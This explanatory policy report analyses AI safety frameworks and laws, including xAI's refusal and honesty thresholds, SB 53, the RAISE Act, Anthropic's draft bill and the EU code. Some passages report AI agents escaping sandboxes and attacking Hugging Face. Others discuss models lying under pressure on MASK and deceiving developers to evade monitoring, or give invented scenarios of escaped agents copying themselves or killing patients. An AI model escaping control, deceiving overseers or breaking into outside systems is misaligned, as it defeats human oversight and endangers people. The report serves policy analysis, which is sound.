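The first limit concerns biological and chemical weapons. xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to develop an internal set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI will accept a system for deployment if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

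Passing shows that the model refuses more than 95% of the restricted questions in this set, but not how much harm its remaining answers could do. Every question counts equally toward the limit, so a model that answers 4 questions out of 100 gets the same result whether those answers are trivial or cover the four hardest steps in making a pathogen.

People can also reword a dangerous question and ask again. If a model has a 1 in 25 chance of answering each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse one question every time and answer another every time, but a determined attacker will look for a wording that works.

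The limit also measures the safeguard rather than the model's underlying ability. A model with an expert's knowledge of pathogens passes if it refuses to share it, while one that answers everything fails even if its answers are useless. This is reasonable for a chatbot that xAI controls. But if thieves stole the weights and trained the model to stop refusing, the test result would not show what they could do with it.

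xAI's second limit, which comes under loss of control, is a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. MASK compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. In an invented example, a tester asks a model whether a drug has a certain side effect, then asks again after telling it to act as the manufacturer's press officer. If the model says yes the first time and no the second, it has lied.

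A model that lies in 49% of these tests would therefore pass. Lowering xAI's limit, even to 1 in 100, would fix only part of the problem. Honesty matters for control because people find it harder to supervise a system that deceives them. However, a model could tell the truth in every test and still break out of its sandbox when given a difficult task, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

xAI had no comparable number for cyberattacks. It said that outside assessments put its models below the offensive skill of a human professional, so it relied on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests, and that it was still looking for steps it could enforce. It also planned to add limits tied to other benchmarks.

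The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI's framework a D. They criticised "gaping holes" in its evaluations, including a lack of data on automated AI research, and found no procedure linking a breach of the thresholds to a deployment decision. They called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". METR, by contrast, listed xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. Both views have some support, because xAI describes its limits as criteria for deployment but its framework introduces them as thresholds that the company "may utilize".

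### How a company could game a published number

A company that has to meet a numerical target can do so without making its product safer. Suppose xAI's test set had 100 restricted questions and a model failed by answering 8 of them. If the company then added 100 crude requests for nerve gas recipes and the model refused them all, its answer rate would fall from 8% to 4%, and the same model would pass. A developer could also train a model to refuse the exact questions in the test. This report has no evidence that xAI has done either, but outsiders can't easily check because the question set is internal.

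Publishing the questions would make the second problem worse and might give attackers a list of what to ask. A better solution is for an independent body to write the questions, keep them secret and replace them regularly. It could also report how often skilled testers get an answer when they can try anything.

Vague definitions can be gamed too. A company that promises to prevent "severe" harm doesn't need to train its model to pass a test, because it can decide afterwards that the harm wasn't severe. Critics can at least say exactly what is wrong with a bad number, such as a limit of 1 in 2.

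A developer could choose a better number using Koessler and colleagues' method, which starts from the risk the developer tolerates and works back to a refusal rate. The Seoul commitments already require companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds, and that explanation is more informative than a figure like 1 in 20.

### When a model counts as released

Google faced a dispute over when it should have published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model card is a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025 but called the release experimental, and said it intended to publish a card when the model became generally available. It published the card about three weeks after the public release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them.

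The commitments don't clearly settle the matter. Companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to report its capabilities and limitations publicly. But the text doesn't define deployment or set a date for the report, and it lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree. Google took the relevant date to be general availability, while its critics thought it was the day the public could first use the model.

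The critics' reading fits the purpose of a public report better. A model that can help someone make a weapon can do so from the first day that person has access, whatever the company calls the release. Google's reading would also let a developer keep a model in an experimental phase for months while millions of people used it. There is a case for letting a small group try an unfinished model before the paperwork is complete, but a company can do that without opening the model to everyone.

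A reporting promise needs a defined deadline, just as a safety promise needs a definition of harm. The commitments could have prevented the argument with one sentence that defined release as the first day that members of the public can use a model and required the report by then.

### Orphan risks

All these frameworks leave out some dangers. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Maynard (2026) uses "orphan risk" to mean an important danger that has no proper place in how companies manage risk. His preprint compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, including their own safety frameworks and the documents they wrote to comply with the law. He rewrote it from a paper he first produced with Fable 5, a model made by one of the companies he was studying.

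Maynard's opening example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework graded this risk from low to critical, and in 2025 the company moved it to its other policies. In May 2026, much of the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company produced in response to Californian and European law. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between. He thinks regulators had begun to influence which risks the company listed.

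He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. He also identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in a company's own framework: whether the company can measure them, whether they are severe enough, whether anyone can audit them, and how much managing them would disadvantage the company against its competitors.

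OpenAI dropped persuasion in the same version that set its high bar for severe harm, and this narrow definition of catastrophe is clearly part of the reason. Using AI to swing an election with false stories might kill nobody and have no obvious financial cost. But even with a lower death threshold, persuasion could have failed OpenAI's other criteria, such as measurability.

Anthropic's history also counts against blaming narrow definitions alone. When the company replaced the figures in its definition of catastrophic risk with the term's "plain meaning", the definition became less exact, but the company also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers.

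Google DeepMind's framework is limited to severe harm, but by December 2025 it included harmful manipulation. This suggests that a company can fit manipulation into a framework for severe risks if it wants to. However, Google may have added manipulation because the European code of practice also names it, so this isn't a clean counterexample.

Listing more harms doesn't help much if a company doesn't have to do anything when those risks become serious. Cohere's framework covers illegal discrimination and child sexual exploitation, and NVIDIA's covers manipulation and large-scale discrimination, but METR found no capability thresholds in either.

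The definition of catastrophe doesn't have to cover everything people might reasonably worry about, and if it did, it would have the concept creep problem that Fearnley and Habli describe. A company that drops a risk from its framework could still publish who is now responsible for it, what limit applies and how that limit changes over time. OpenAI said where it had moved persuasion, but Maynard points out that it published no thresholds there and no record of successive versions.

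### A standards body run by the companies

The twelve frameworks differ so much that a common standard would be useful. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The idea was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers.

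The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). By late September they were going ahead "without government oversight" and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays more details of the plan from The Information. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. This last task could fix much of what is wrong with the Seoul promises. For example, a common rule could define "deploying" or set out the minimum that thresholds must contain.

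The body would also decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round. Some people in the industry worried that these developers would have little say in standards that might later apply to them.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had made a stronger version of this complaint on 13 September, accusing the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write the rules, who could take part and who would benefit.

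Cohere has its own interest in the outcome. Its framework got the lowest score of the twelve, so a demanding common standard would probably require it to change more than Anthropic or OpenAI. Gomez could still be right, because three companies that write the standard could set it at whatever they already do, which would put a heavy burden on their smaller competitors and none on them. They could also set it too low for everybody, then defend a dangerous release by saying it met the industry standard.

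Many experts share the concern about who decides. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 of them in 2024, and they generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds, not AI companies alone or governments alone. The comparison with FINRA also supports Gomez, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and can reject its rules, a check that a body without government oversight would lack.

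The companies can fairly answer that they asked for government involvement and didn't get it. 李 reports that the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, that the plan stalled after Meta's and NVIDIA's chief executives publicly opposed it, and that officials then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. If the alternative is twelve separate frameworks with a median score of 18%, even a self-interested standard might be an improvement. It would be safer if it included outside experts and smaller developers, and if somebody other than the three founding companies could change it.

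The body does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, but a separate effort had progressed further. In September, six companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord, under which they will meet regularly to set safety standards. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the accord could give them some protection under antitrust law. This matters because a lawsuit already accuses four of them of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

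According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents would have failed that test in July, although their actions caused no deaths. Auditors will still need to know what counts as unexpected, and the companies have until the end of January to define it.

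## California's 50-death threshold and the federal bills that followed

California law defines catastrophic risk in terms that no developer can change. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, it is roughly the risk that an AI model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York has adopted the same definition. In October 2026, news broke that Anthropic wanted Congress to use the same figures for a different purpose, to decide when a court may suspend a model.

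### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have barred developers from commercially or publicly using a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a "critical harm", according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. SB 53 has no such ban, but it requires developers to plan for catastrophic risks, publish their plans and report serious incidents.

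New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set its threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. In March 2026 she signed an amended version that closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

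The table compares the three texts, using AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act and, for SB 1047's reporting deadline, Inside Global Tech.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Same as SB 53 |
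| Money | At least $500 million in damage | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property | Same as SB 53 |
| Causal link | The model causes or enables the harm | The developer's work on the model, or its use of the model, materially contributes to the harm in a single incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Listed pathways | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model acting largely on its own | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading control | Same as SB 53 |
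| Main exclusions | Publicly available information, and harm from other software if the model didn't materially contribute | The same two, plus lawful federal activity and falls in share value | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours after discovery | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |

### How SB 53's definition works

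The definition sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for likelihood. A risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and the law defines neither term. One developer could treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of 60 deaths as material, and another could dismiss it.

Deaths and serious injuries count equally toward the threshold, and their total must exceed 50. An attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 21 passes, but one that kills 50 and injures nobody else does not. Property damage has a separate threshold, so an attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither.

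The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, which is easier to satisfy than Anthropic's 2023 condition that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without the model. If a terrorist gets expert help from two companies' models and could have managed with either one, both may have contributed materially. The harm doesn't count if the developer shows that the same information was publicly available in a similar form from another source, such as a textbook. That source can't be a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data, so a rival's chatbot wouldn't qualify.

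The harm can arise from developing, storing, using or deploying the model, so the definition covers unreleased models and models whose weights are stolen.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually. Without them, almost any product with enough users would eventually count as a catastrophe. Cars, for example, kill more than 50 people every week in any large country. But the law doesn't define an incident. A pathogen that spreads for six months from one release is probably a single incident. It is less clear whether a court would say the same of one model that attacks 30 hospitals over a year, using the same flaw each time. SB 1047 avoided some of this difficulty by referring to damage from "cyberattacks", in the plural.

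The harm must also follow one of three pathways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This list has a large gap. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to plan and write an attack on a payments network, checks every step, and causes $2 billion in damage, twice the law's threshold for a catastrophe. None of the three pathways covers the attack, because the gang supervised the model, the model followed its instructions, and no CBRN weapon was involved.

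The exclusion for lawful federal activity means that a lawful military operation using a model would not count, however many people it killed. The exclusion for equity means that a $100 billion fall in the value of a company's shares after an accident would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

### Incidents that a developer must report

SB 53 separately defines a "critical safety incident", which a developer has to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

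1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

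Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control becomes reportable once one person is injured, a threshold far below 50. But a theft that hasn't hurt anyone yet is not reportable, even though the thieves could use the model for years. Deception is the only trigger that doesn't require harm to have occurred.

Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed its definition of critical safety incidents to those causing harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law's whistleblower protections still use a slightly wider definition, which covers the theft of model weights even if it leads only to property damage. An employee responsible for managing such risks could therefore face a critical safety incident under that definition that the company doesn't have to report.

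The public would not see most of this information. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. If OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face, outsiders couldn't learn of the report through a public records request.

### Why 50 people and $1 billion

SB 53 begins with a long list of findings about the benefits of AI, the value of transparency and the possibility of catastrophe. None of them explains why the thresholds are 50 people and $1 billion.

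The best available explanation for the figures is political bargaining. Mowshowitz, who has followed these bills closely, describes such thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted lower figures, and the industry, which wanted higher ones. The history of the bills fits this account. California doubled its financial threshold after the veto. New York halved its death threshold when lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act to follow California, which suggests they wanted the two laws to match, not that they had learned anything new about how many deaths make a catastrophe. Britain's criterion for large industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but SB 53 doesn't refer to it.

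The two figures are roughly consistent. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, 50 deaths correspond to $500 million, so a purely financial disaster has to be about twice as bad to qualify. The mismatch in Anthropic's 2023 examples was larger.

Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who the law covers. The law doesn't require a similar review of its definition of "catastrophic risk".

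### When a company's own words become binding

SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. If it breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

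California's law makes a company's safety framework legally binding. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its own thresholds risked embarrassment. In California, if a company writes that it will have outside biologists test every new model and then releases one without the tests, it has broken the law, even though the law never required those tests. This allowed the Midas Project to base its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's own wording.

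The legislature let companies decide most of what their frameworks say. A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its use of outside assessors and the dangers of using models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any threshold, so a company could comply by describing a very high one.

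This arrangement gives companies a reason to write vaguely. For example, one company might promise not to release a model that answers more than 1% of a set of dangerous questions, while another might promise to take the results of safety tests into account. If both release a model that answers 5% of the questions, only the first has violated its framework.

The fine alone is probably too small to have much effect. A company that barely qualifies, with $500 million in yearly revenue, takes in $1 million in less than a day. A finding that the company had broken its word might do more damage, particularly if injured people or other states then sued.

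New York, however, requires a company to describe its approach "in detail", a phrase absent from California's law, so a New York regulator could object to a framework that says almost nothing. Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publishes a cautious framework therefore still takes a legal risk if it makes grander claims elsewhere.

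A company can also escape a precise promise by changing it. Neither law prohibits a company from weakening its framework, but the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Developers can therefore replace a bad test, and critics can examine the justification. However, a company that expects its next model to fail could raise the threshold first.

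There is some evidence that companies are separating their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic addresses California's definition in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI has written a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, shortly after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its figures for catastrophe and its commitment to pause. The timing suggests a connection, but only weakly, because Anthropic gave other reasons for the change and had begun loosening its policy earlier.

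Before SB 53 passed, an analyst for the technology trade group Chamber of Progress complained that it would punish missing paperwork instead of actual harm, and do so "without clear standards". *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes this criticism and reports that Anthropic supported the bill because it would formalise what leading companies already did. Both descriptions are fair, because the law made existing practice a duty without deciding whether that practice was good enough.

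Violations are also hard to discover. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). A precise framework helps because a whistleblower can point to the sentence that the company violated.

### Anthropic's draft bill

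On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal law on AI safety. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays the main provisions:

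1. Outside evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, periodically examine each large developer and its models. The developer can pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. If an evaluator finds an imminent risk of a listed kind, it tells the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
3. The department can ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
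4. No other federal department, agency or officer may suspend it.

The draft would also override some state laws on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI was one of the angriest critics. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his argument that two parts of the draft are much worse together. The draft appears to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model, so only the federal government would have that power. To use it, the government would have to meet what Calvin calls an "absurdly high bar" by showing an imminent catastrophe and explaining in detail why nothing short of suspension would prevent it. The judge would not have to defer to the department's findings, and would have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer. Calvin concluded that the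 law would leave people less protected than they already are.

That loss would have practical effects, because states have been asking courts to restrict AI companies under general laws that set no minimum number of deaths. California has sued OpenAI over an attack that killed nobody, and eight states have asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

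Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to the critics. He said the threshold was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law" and didn't remove companies' liability or the government's other powers. He added that it was probably time to reconsider the figures. He also said that the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse, but that the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody ever could. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also by Mowshowitz, reproduces much of the reply.

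Cimino is right about the figures, but the rest of the draft's test is harder to meet than California's. It requires the risk to be imminent, which SB 53 doesn't. The draft's list of dangers, as Politico described it, includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, but leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and the autonomous crimes in SB 53. If that description is complete, a judge couldn't suspend a model that was about to help somebody release nerve gas in a crowded station. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the list also omits fraud committed with AI.

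Cimino's assurance about the government's other powers is also hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspensions by any other agency. He named export controls as one power that would remain. In June 2026, Anthropic halted access to two of its models for nearly three weeks because of export restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. It isn't clear whether the draft would allow the government to impose such restrictions again.

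Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, had a more mixed opinion. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing more than its rivals. He liked its requirement that developers employ auditors continuously, and its rules on the information auditors can see. But he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives, because it gave the government almost no power to write further rules and less power to shut down models in an emergency. He could see a reason to limit both powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them.

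He later objected that auditors would have to register but the government wouldn't license them, so they might compete for business by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. This also matters for the threshold, because if the evaluator never reports an imminent risk, the department may have no evidence to take to a judge.

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused Anthropic of falling short of its own standard. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress shouldn't override state law without a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the framework the company was proposing. Bores thought the draft was weaker than that framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the provisions on state law to make clearer that states keep an important role.

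### A threshold for reports and a threshold for stopping a model

California's figures work tolerably well in SB 53 because they only determine which risks a developer has to plan for and describe. A company that has prepared for an attack that could kill 60 people has done most of the work needed to prepare for one that could kill 40. If a threshold of 50 deaths is too high, some frameworks will be less complete than they should be.

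In Anthropic's draft, the same 50-death threshold determines whether the federal government can stop a model. If officials had excellent evidence that an escaped model was about to kill 40 people, the draft would give a judge no power to suspend it. The draft also provides no lesser measures for risks just below the threshold, such as a shorter suspension or court-ordered monitoring. If the law also prevented states from acting, there might be no other authority able to intervene.

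The law can demand a better reason for suspending a model than for requiring a report without setting a higher death threshold. It could require stronger evidence, limit the first suspension to a few days, or give the company a quick hearing before a judge. A suspension might interrupt the work of millions of people and cost a company billions of dollars, while a report takes some staff time. Anthropic also has good reason to worry about a government that can suspend its products at will.

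Cimino himself compared the proposed power to the emergency rules for workplace safety. Under American law, a judge can act on an immediate danger of death or serious physical harm to workers, and Mowshowitz notes that the judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The danger doesn't have to threaten more than 50 workers, so the comparison is a good argument for removing that figure from the draft.

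The imminence requirement works poorly for the largest risks. Suppose evaluators find that a model can coach beginners through making a pathogen that could kill a million people. They know of nobody who is trying, and they estimate a 1 in 100 chance of such an attack over the next five years. The expected number of deaths is 10,000, and the possible death toll is 20,000 times the 50-death threshold. The developer could still plausibly argue that the risk is not imminent, but by the time somebody is about to release the pathogen, suspending the model would no longer help.

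This kind of evidence also tends to remain ambiguous, as Anthropic found after it activated its ASL-3 protections. A government department with less access would find it even harder to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was likely and near.

A law could avoid this by using different triggers for different responses. If a model escapes its developer's control, the law could require a report within a day and a short suspension of the work involved, whatever the damage. It could require evidence of a risk to many lives before a longer or wider suspension. Anthropic's draft does some of this. According to Cimino, it requires a developer to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and it lets a court halt internal use as well as public release. Mowshowitz calls the power to halt internal use a big improvement on earlier proposals.

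### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses nearly the same figures as SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) says the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An attack with exactly 50 victims would count under the FRONTIER Act, as that summary describes it, but not under SB 53.

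The difference in pathways matters more. The FRONTIER Act counts a model's help in developing or releasing a cyber weapon, if that help isn't otherwise publicly available. This would probably cover the criminal gang in the earlier example, whose $2 billion attack falls outside SB 53 because people supervised it.

The FRONTIER Act also uses its definition to decide when the government can intervene. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. Anthropic's draft would require the secretary's department to persuade a judge first. The FRONTIER Act's process is quicker but easier to abuse, and the act too would not cover a model expected to cause 40 deaths.

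Unlike SB 53, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also addresses how much risk is acceptable. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate.

Comparing benefits with risks could permit almost anything if assessors applied it as simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer expects its model to bring $100 billion in benefits. A catastrophe that killed 1,000 people, at $10 million per death, would count as a loss of $10 billion. The benefits would exceed the loss even if the catastrophe were certain to happen. No regulator would apply the test so crudely, but the example shows why aviation and nuclear regulators limit the risk itself and don't let a manufacturer offset it with the value of air travel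 or electricity.

### Three invented incidents

The table applies SB 53 and Anthropic's draft to three incidents, assuming that each causes no other serious injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage.

| Incident | Above the SB 53 threshold? | Reportable under SB 53? | Could a judge suspend the model under Anthropic's draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes its developer's control and cuts the power to a hospital, and 40 patients die | No | Yes, because a loss of control caused deaths | Only if a further attack might soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people |
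| Sixty people in 60 towns die, one at a time, after following a chatbot's wrong advice about drug doses | No | No | No |
| An agent escapes and copies itself to an outside server, and staff delete the copy before it hurts anyone | No | Only if the agent deceived its developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Only if a further escape might soon lead to harm above the threshold |

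The hospital attack would become a catastrophe under SB 53 if it also seriously injured 11 survivors. If a person instead killed the 40 people by using expert advice from a chatbot to release a poisonous gas, the developer might have nothing to report, because it never lost control of the model, nobody stole the weights and the model deceived no one. The attorney general could argue that the attack was a catastrophic risk that materialised and happened to kill fewer people than it might have, but the company could answer that the definition requires more than 50 victims. Under SB 1047, 40 deaths would probably have counted as mass casualties, but the bill gave no number, so that would have been open to argument too.

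The 60 deaths from bad advice fall outside SB 53 for two independent reasons. They are separate incidents, and bad medical advice isn't one of the listed pathways. Families could still sue the company under ordinary liability law. It would be less clear whether the deaths met the 50-death threshold if one escaped agent had killed 60 patients in different towns by tampering with their insulin pumps. A prosecutor would call the escape a single incident with 60 victims, while the company would call it 60 incidents with one victim each. Every death would be reportable either way, because each resulted from a loss of control.

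The harmless escape shows the weakness in SB 53's reporting rule. The company might have to report the escape if the agent hid its activity from the company's monitors. It would not have to if the agent got out through an unsecured route without needing to deceive anyone, although that case may reveal worse security. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any listed event that raised the risk of a critical harm, whether or not anybody was hurt.

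The attack on Hugging Face resembles the harmless escape, except that the agents broke into another company's systems. Mowshowitz writes that it would not have triggered anything under the existing thresholds because it killed nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, but SB 53's provision on deception could apply if the agents misled OpenAI. According to Cimino, Anthropic's draft would have required a report. Suspending the model under the draft would have been difficult, however, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading AI companies had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

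### The bills since October

In early November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's proposal as an early, private draft. No member of Congress appears to have introduced it by early December 2026, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the revisions Cimino promised.

The FRONTIER Act hasn't passed either. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan, one of its sponsors, released an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet public at the end of that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her fellow sponsor Obernolte has not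 agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

The midterm elections strengthened her position, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Obernolte hopes to get an AI bill from the summer through the House before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill it describes would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year, so it may be a different proposal.

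States are unlikely to give up their own laws easily. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a federal proposal to block state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep their powers over matters such as fraud and children's online safety.

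Trahan's new version would also require developers to report more kinds of safety incidents and to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build their successors. These changes would give the government more information about dangers that haven't yet killed anyone. None of the reported changes would lower the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

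## The European code that makes developers set their own limits

The European Union's AI Act, agreed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it sets no threshold like the 50 deaths in California's law. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, but it has to write down its criteria, justify them and show them to a regulator.

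### What counts as a systemic risk

The safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, reproduces the Act's definition. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
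3. It can spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

The definition covers more kinds of harm than California's, but it doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage counts as "significant". Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether an AI system that might kill 40 hospital patients poses a systemic risk. Bad medical advice from a chatbot might not qualify, however many people it killed, because weaker models give bad advice too.

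The first condition also makes the definition change as models improve. Suppose only the best models of 2026 can coach a beginner through making a pathogen, and hundreds of cheap models can do it by 2029. The danger would be greater in 2029, but a developer could argue that the risk was no longer specific to the most advanced models. The code's chairs wanted a narrow scope. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and the chairs worried that this threshold would soon cover hundreds of models.

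The code is more specific than the Act, because it names four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess:

- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing such accidents
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or important decision-makers

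OpenAI had removed persuasion, which overlaps with the last of these, from its Preparedness Framework three months earlier. The code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, and suggests areas such as major accidents, privacy and the concentration of power.

### What a signatory has to write

Each signatory writes a safety framework with the following parts.

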